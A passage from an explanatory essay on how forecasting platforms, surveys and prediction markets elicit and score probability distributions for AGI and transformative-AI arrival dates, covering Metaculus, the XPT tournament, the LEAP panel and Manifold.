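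The same update let question writers leave an end of the range open, so that forecasters could give some probability to dates after the last one shown. On a date question, this probability covers both "later" and "never". Forecasters couldn't enter it directly, because the site calculated it from the part of the curve beyond the end of the range. To give "never" a 20% probability, a forecaster had to move or widen the curve until 20% of it lay beyond the last date, which also changed the probabilities for earlier dates.

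Metaculus' *New feature* let forecasters combine up to five curves, each with its own weight. (The current Metaculus help page says users can add up to four, which may mean four on top of the first.) A forecaster can now give 80% to the dates she expects and 20% to a curve centered far beyond the end of the question's date range.

The announcement gave two reasons for the change: some forecasts need fat tails, and in others the most likely values lie on opposite sides of the range. Adding a wide curve to a narrow one with the same center fattens the tails and never creates a valley, however different their widths. Curves with different centers can create one if they are far enough apart. For two logistic curves with equal weights and widths, this happens when the distance between the centers is more than 1.2 times the interquartile range of each curve (the distance from its 25% date to its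 75% date). For normal curves the figure is 1.5, so the switch to logistic curves made valleys slightly easier to create.

Combining curves of different widths can leave a deep valley between their peaks. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% weight to a curve with quartiles of 2029 and 2031, and 80% to one with quartiles of 2040 and 2050. The combined density is 6.1% a year in 2030, falls to 1.6% in 2034, and rises to 4.4% in 2045. The forecaster may have meant only "perhaps soon, otherwise probably in the 2040s", with no particular view about 2034.

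Metaculus stores every forecast as 201 cumulative probabilities spread across the question's range. Each value must exceed the previous one by at least 0.005 and at most 20 percentage points. If the range is open at the late end, at least 0.1% of the probability must lie beyond it. These rules prevent stretches of zero density and extreme spikes, but they still allow dips in the density.

### The crowd's dates for AGI

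Metaculus has two long-running questions on the date of the first "general" AI system and of the first "weakly general" one, which has to meet a lower bar. The general system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The table shows the quartiles of the crowd's forecasts in snapshots from early 2025, earlier in 2026 and the second half of 2026.

| Question | Snapshot | 25% | Median | 75% |
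|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| General AI | Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Weakly general AI | Earlier in 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 | March 2032 |
| Weakly general AI | Second half of 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |

The passage of time could explain the new 25% date for general AI, but not the 75% date, which moved 18 months earlier. New evidence or new forecasters must have caused that change. Within a year, all three dates for weakly general AI moved earlier.

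The latest quartiles for general AI show no dip. The average is 9.5% a year between the 25% date and the median, and 4.2% a year from the median to the 75% date. The average before March 2028 is harder to calculate, because a forecast stands until its owner updates it, and old forecasts may still put probability on dates that have passed. The crowd forecast is also a median, and the survey data showed that taking a median can add or remove dips.

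Each of these curves is coherent, but the site has no way to make forecasts for different questions consistent with each other. A third question is about the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28. Adding 28 months to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. That order would be strange, although medians don't add up exactly and only 357 people answered the third question, against about 1,900 for general AI.

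### What a dip costs

Metaculus uses the logarithmic score for date forecasts. The table shows how much a dip in the curve can worsen a forecast's score. The invented forecaster's straight-line curve gives 3% a year from 2032 to 2042. Her software could instead draw 3.5% a year for four years, 1% a year for two and 3.5% a year for the last four. Both curves pass through her answers. The scores are penalties, so lower is better, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is calculated from 2027 to 2062.

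| TAI arrives at the start of | Logarithmic, even curve | Logarithmic, with dip | CRPS, even curve | CRPS, with dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 9.30 | 9.31 |
| 2037 (inside the dip) | 3.51 | 4.61 | 7.53 | 7.62 |

If TAI arrives inside the dip, the logarithmic penalty rises by 1.1 because the density there is a third of what it was. The CRPS worsens by only about 1% because the curves' cumulative probabilities never differ by more than two percentage points.

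If she believes the even curve, the dip has only a 6% chance of mattering this much, and the higher density on either side recovers part of the loss. Her expected loss is about 0.03 on the logarithmic score and 0.001 on the CRPS. So an unintended dip is a small mistake on average, but it occasionally brings a large penalty under the logarithmic score.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two rules that reduce the penalty further. The site adds 1% of the density of a flat forecast over the whole range to every density, so even a date the forecaster ruled out can't produce an infinite loss. It also averages each score over the question's planned lifetime, counting any time left after the event as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could gain by overstating the chance of early arrival, since a question can resolve early only if the event happens.

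The question about general AI opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. On the site's Baseline scale, where a flat forecast gets zero, the drop from 3% to 1% lowers a forecaster's score by about 55 points at any one moment. If the invented forecaster enters her curve at the start of 2027 and general AI arrives ten years later, her forecast will have stood for less than 6% of the question's planned life. She therefore loses only about 3 points, which gives her little reason to check the shape of her curve.

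### Percentiles from AI forecasters

Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI systems. Instead of using a slider, a language model can state a few percentiles, such as the dates for 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and software turns them into the 201 values. Metaculus's documentation recommends joining the percentiles with straight lines and then mixing in a small uniform distribution, so that the cumulative curve rises everywhere. The uniform part adds the same density at every point, so it can't create or remove a dip, and any dip comes from the stated percentiles.

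Repeated values can also cause errors when software converts percentiles into a distribution. In a test case from Metaculus developers, a model forecasts how many countries will join a treaty and gives 12 for every percentile from 10% to 90%. The forecast implies near certainty of 12, but the software put most of the probability just below 12, in the bin for 11. One developer's code moved repeated values slightly up to keep them in order, while another developer argued that they should move down. The developers also reported a run in which the software rejected the whole forecast because the model gave the same percentile several times in a row.

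Forecasts of AI arrival could easily run into the first problem, because models tend to answer in whole years. Suppose a model's beliefs at the start of 2027 follow a lognormal curve with a median five years away and σ = 0.9. Its 10% date is 1.6 years away and its 20% date is 2.3 years away. Rounded to whole years, both become the start of 2029. The software has to fit ten percentage points of probability into an instant, and they end up in 2028 or 2029 depending on which way it moves them. Asking the model to answer in months would avoid this.

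### Drawing timelines in public

In *Forecasting Thread* (2020), on the forum LessWrong, people posted graphs of their timelines for human-level AI. They made the graphs with Elicit, which was then a forecasting tool from the research organization Ought. Users entered probabilities for several intervals, and Elicit displayed the resulting curve.

In the discussion that led to the thread, one reader found it a bit weird to put 10% on the next 15 years and 40% on the ten years after that. The average probability per year jumps from 0.7% to 4%, which seemed to imply a strong view about the next two decades. Another reader suspected that many people would revise their forecasts once they saw them plotted.

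Ben Pace, one of the organizers, revised his forecast. His quick first version gave 30% to a world that coordinates to delay AGI, and he predicted that questions about the forecast would embarrass him into changing it. Another participant told him that 30% was far too optimistic. He also noticed that he had put some probability between 2080 and 2100 when he meant after 2100. His second version gave 20% to the next 15 years, 55% to 2035–2070, 10% to 2070–2100 and 15% to later dates. He said the 10% was there to "fill out" the years to 2100, so it shouldn't be treated as a considered view about the 2080s.

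Others built their curves from separate arguments. One used the rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least twice as long as it already has. Counting from 1956, that gave quartiles of 21, 64 and 192 years, the same as the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. Ethan Perez estimated a 1 in 4 chance that existing methods would lead to AGI by multiplying the probabilities of three stages (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2), and drew a separate curve for that scenario. He later said he would have updated more if Elicit had made it easy to average his curve with other people's. An Ought researcher then mixed his scenario with the rule-of-thumb forecast, which moved his median from 2046 to 2040.

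*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* counts 14 forecasts and two people who announced changes in the thread. A mixture of the forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. The organizers attached little importance to that date because participants had used different definitions of AGI. They valued the common template more because it made people give numbers for the entire range, which made it easy to find the years on which two people disagreed enough to bet. But a template can also lead people to enter numbers only to fill an empty box, as happened with Pace's 10%.

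The organizers also suggested that *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* could lead to a tool that infers distributions from answers to easier questions, such as the average year AGI would arrive if larger models turn out to be enough. This resembles SHELF's extension method, but without a facilitator to check the answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions. Over four months, they made forecasts alone and in teams and wrote out their reasons. The outcomes of the long-range questions would come too late to use for scoring, so the organizers based rewards on how forecasters' answers compared with those of other participants.

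The tournament used both forms of question, but for different milestones. The fixed-probability question was about "advanced AI", a single system that passes a Turing test, a programming test and two other tests. The fixed-year question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023) reports the medians in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

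| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, 5% date | 2035 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Advanced AI, 50% date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 95% date | 2120 | 2097 | 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

These are separate medians, not values read from fitted curves. A lognormal close to the superforecasters' three dates gives advanced AI a roughly 30% chance by 2050, compared with 20.5% for Bostrom's affirmation. The gap is plausible if passing the tests is easier than convincing Bostrom. The last column is weak evidence because its dates come from nine people and its probabilities from five.

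A survey after the tournament produced much later forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or something equally profound. For TAI, defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, the median was 3.8% by 2070. But the same group's median for growth above 15% by 2100 was lower, at 3%. If the same 78 people answered both questions, at least one of them must have incoherently given a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, since otherwise the median for 2100 would have been at least as high. Software could have caught this by showing each person their two answers together.

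Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain that gap. The superforecasters' answers still depended on how the question was asked, even though discussion during the tournament had brought their dates for advanced AI closer together. The standard deviation of their medians fell by 38%, while among the AI experts it rose by 35%.

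### Quartiles and fitted curves in LEAP

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. To forecast a quantity, panelists usually give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles by dragging points on a chart or typing numbers. The software rejects quantiles that are out of order, and the analysts drop any it misses.

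They score each quantile separately. If the forecast for quantile τ is q and the outcome is y, the penalty is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

Eyting and Schmidt used the same unequal penalties to elicit quantiles. The score depends only on the three stated numbers, so it doesn't reward thinking about the tails, and a dip between two quartiles doesn't affect it.

The analysts combine the panel's views by fitting a curve to each person's quartiles and averaging the curves. They use a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution if it has only one. They weight the average to make the panel resemble the experts originally invited. Across the questions with quantiles, individuals' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement between them for 51%. Murphy and colleagues warn that the tails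 are less reliable because panelists give no quantiles below 25% or above 75%.

The fit minimizes errors in the quantiles, whereas the AI Impacts analysis minimizes errors in the probabilities. For arrival dates, quantile errors would be measured in years, so missing a late quartile by ten years would count far more than missing an early one by two, even if the early miss matters more to someone planning for the next decade.

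A beta distribution can also have a dip in the middle. Suppose a panelist is asked to assume that AGI arrives between 2026 and 2100, and gives quartiles of 2035, 2060 and 2090. The fitted beta is highest at the two ends. Her answers require this shape, because they put a quarter of the probability in the last ten years, but she may have forgotten that the question excluded later dates.

A single-peaked curve fits the experts' AGI dates that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026, because the average probability per year rises slightly and then falls. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

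AI progress was already close to exceeding some forecasts for nearer milestones. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left. The median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

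The next two waves covered harms and benefits. In one, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. A single probability for a fixed year like this doesn't show how the chance is spread over the years up to 2050.

### A share of the panel is not a probability

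In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that date, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The first version of the LEAP paper reported this as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability that something happens. Someone certain that the panel will split evenly should answer 50%, and that says nothing about how likely rapid progress is. In general, the expected share is

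P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Under the squared-error rule that LEAP used, her best answer is 36%. If she answered 23% instead, the same shares would imply that she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

Probably few panelists did this calculation. The full question is more than three pages long, and one superforecaster admitted he had misread it. titotal concludes that nobody can know which question the respondents thought they were answering. That seems right, so neither 23% nor 4% is a reliable estimate of what the experts believed.

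The institute corrected the paper, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, which would leave a direct question with no agreed answer to score, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. It also said the question separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what they expect other experts to conclude. Ezra Karger, a co-author, said the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate them.

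titotal would ask for the probability directly and add a second question that can be scored. This costs a little more of the panelists' time, but it is clearly better for anyone who wants to use the answer as a probability.

The 2026 AGI question avoids the main error because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But the answer still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. If a panelist thinks experts will take two years to recognize AGI, every date she gives will be two years later than her date for AGI itself.

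### Markets with a contract for each deadline

A prediction market can produce a cumulative probability curve without any trader having to state one, by offering a separate contract for each deadline. Each contract pays $1 if TAI arrives by its deadline, so a price of 30 cents for the 2042 contract suggests a probability of about 30%.

Trading pushes those prices towards the right order because traders can profit when the contract for a later date costs less than the one for an earlier date. Suppose the contract for the start of 2032 costs 35 cents and the one for the start of 2042 costs 30. A trader can bet against the first for 65 cents and buy the second for 30, spending 95 cents. If TAI arrives before 2032, the second contract pays $1. If it doesn't, the bet against the first pays $1, and she still holds the 2042 contract. She makes at least 5 cents either way.

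But she may have to wait five years for the guaranteed dollar. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the prices would have to be about 18 cents out of order for the guaranteed payment alone to make the trade worthwhile. Fees increase the gap she needs. If she pays 2 cents on each half of the trade, she keeps only 1 of the 5 cents.

Long horizons also weaken the link between price and belief. If the invented forecaster, who gives TAI a 40% chance by 2042, had to tie up her money for 15 years and could earn the same 4% elsewhere, she would buy the contract only below 22 cents and bet against it only above 67. She would have no reason to trade at any price in between, so a price in that range reveals little about what she thinks. The gap is narrower if the exchange pays interest on the money it holds, or for traders who expect to sell early.

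Arbitrage does not remove a dip in the probability for a period, because the cumulative probability still rises. A trader who thinks the market undervalues 2032–2034 can buy the 2034 contract and bet against the 2032 one, but she risks losing money. In a thin market, the dip may not be real. If buyers offer 8 cents and sellers ask 12 for the 2032 contract, and the figures for 2034 are 11 and 15, the midpoints imply a 3% chance for those two years, but betting on that period would cost 7 cents. Prices from trades on different days can be even further apart.

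The play-money market Manifold mirrors Metaculus's question on general AI. In spring 2026 it showed an expected arrival year of about 2036, with only about 10,000 units of play money involved. That is several years later than the Metaculus median, but the two needn't conflict, because an expected year is a mean, and a long late tail pulls the mean later than the median.
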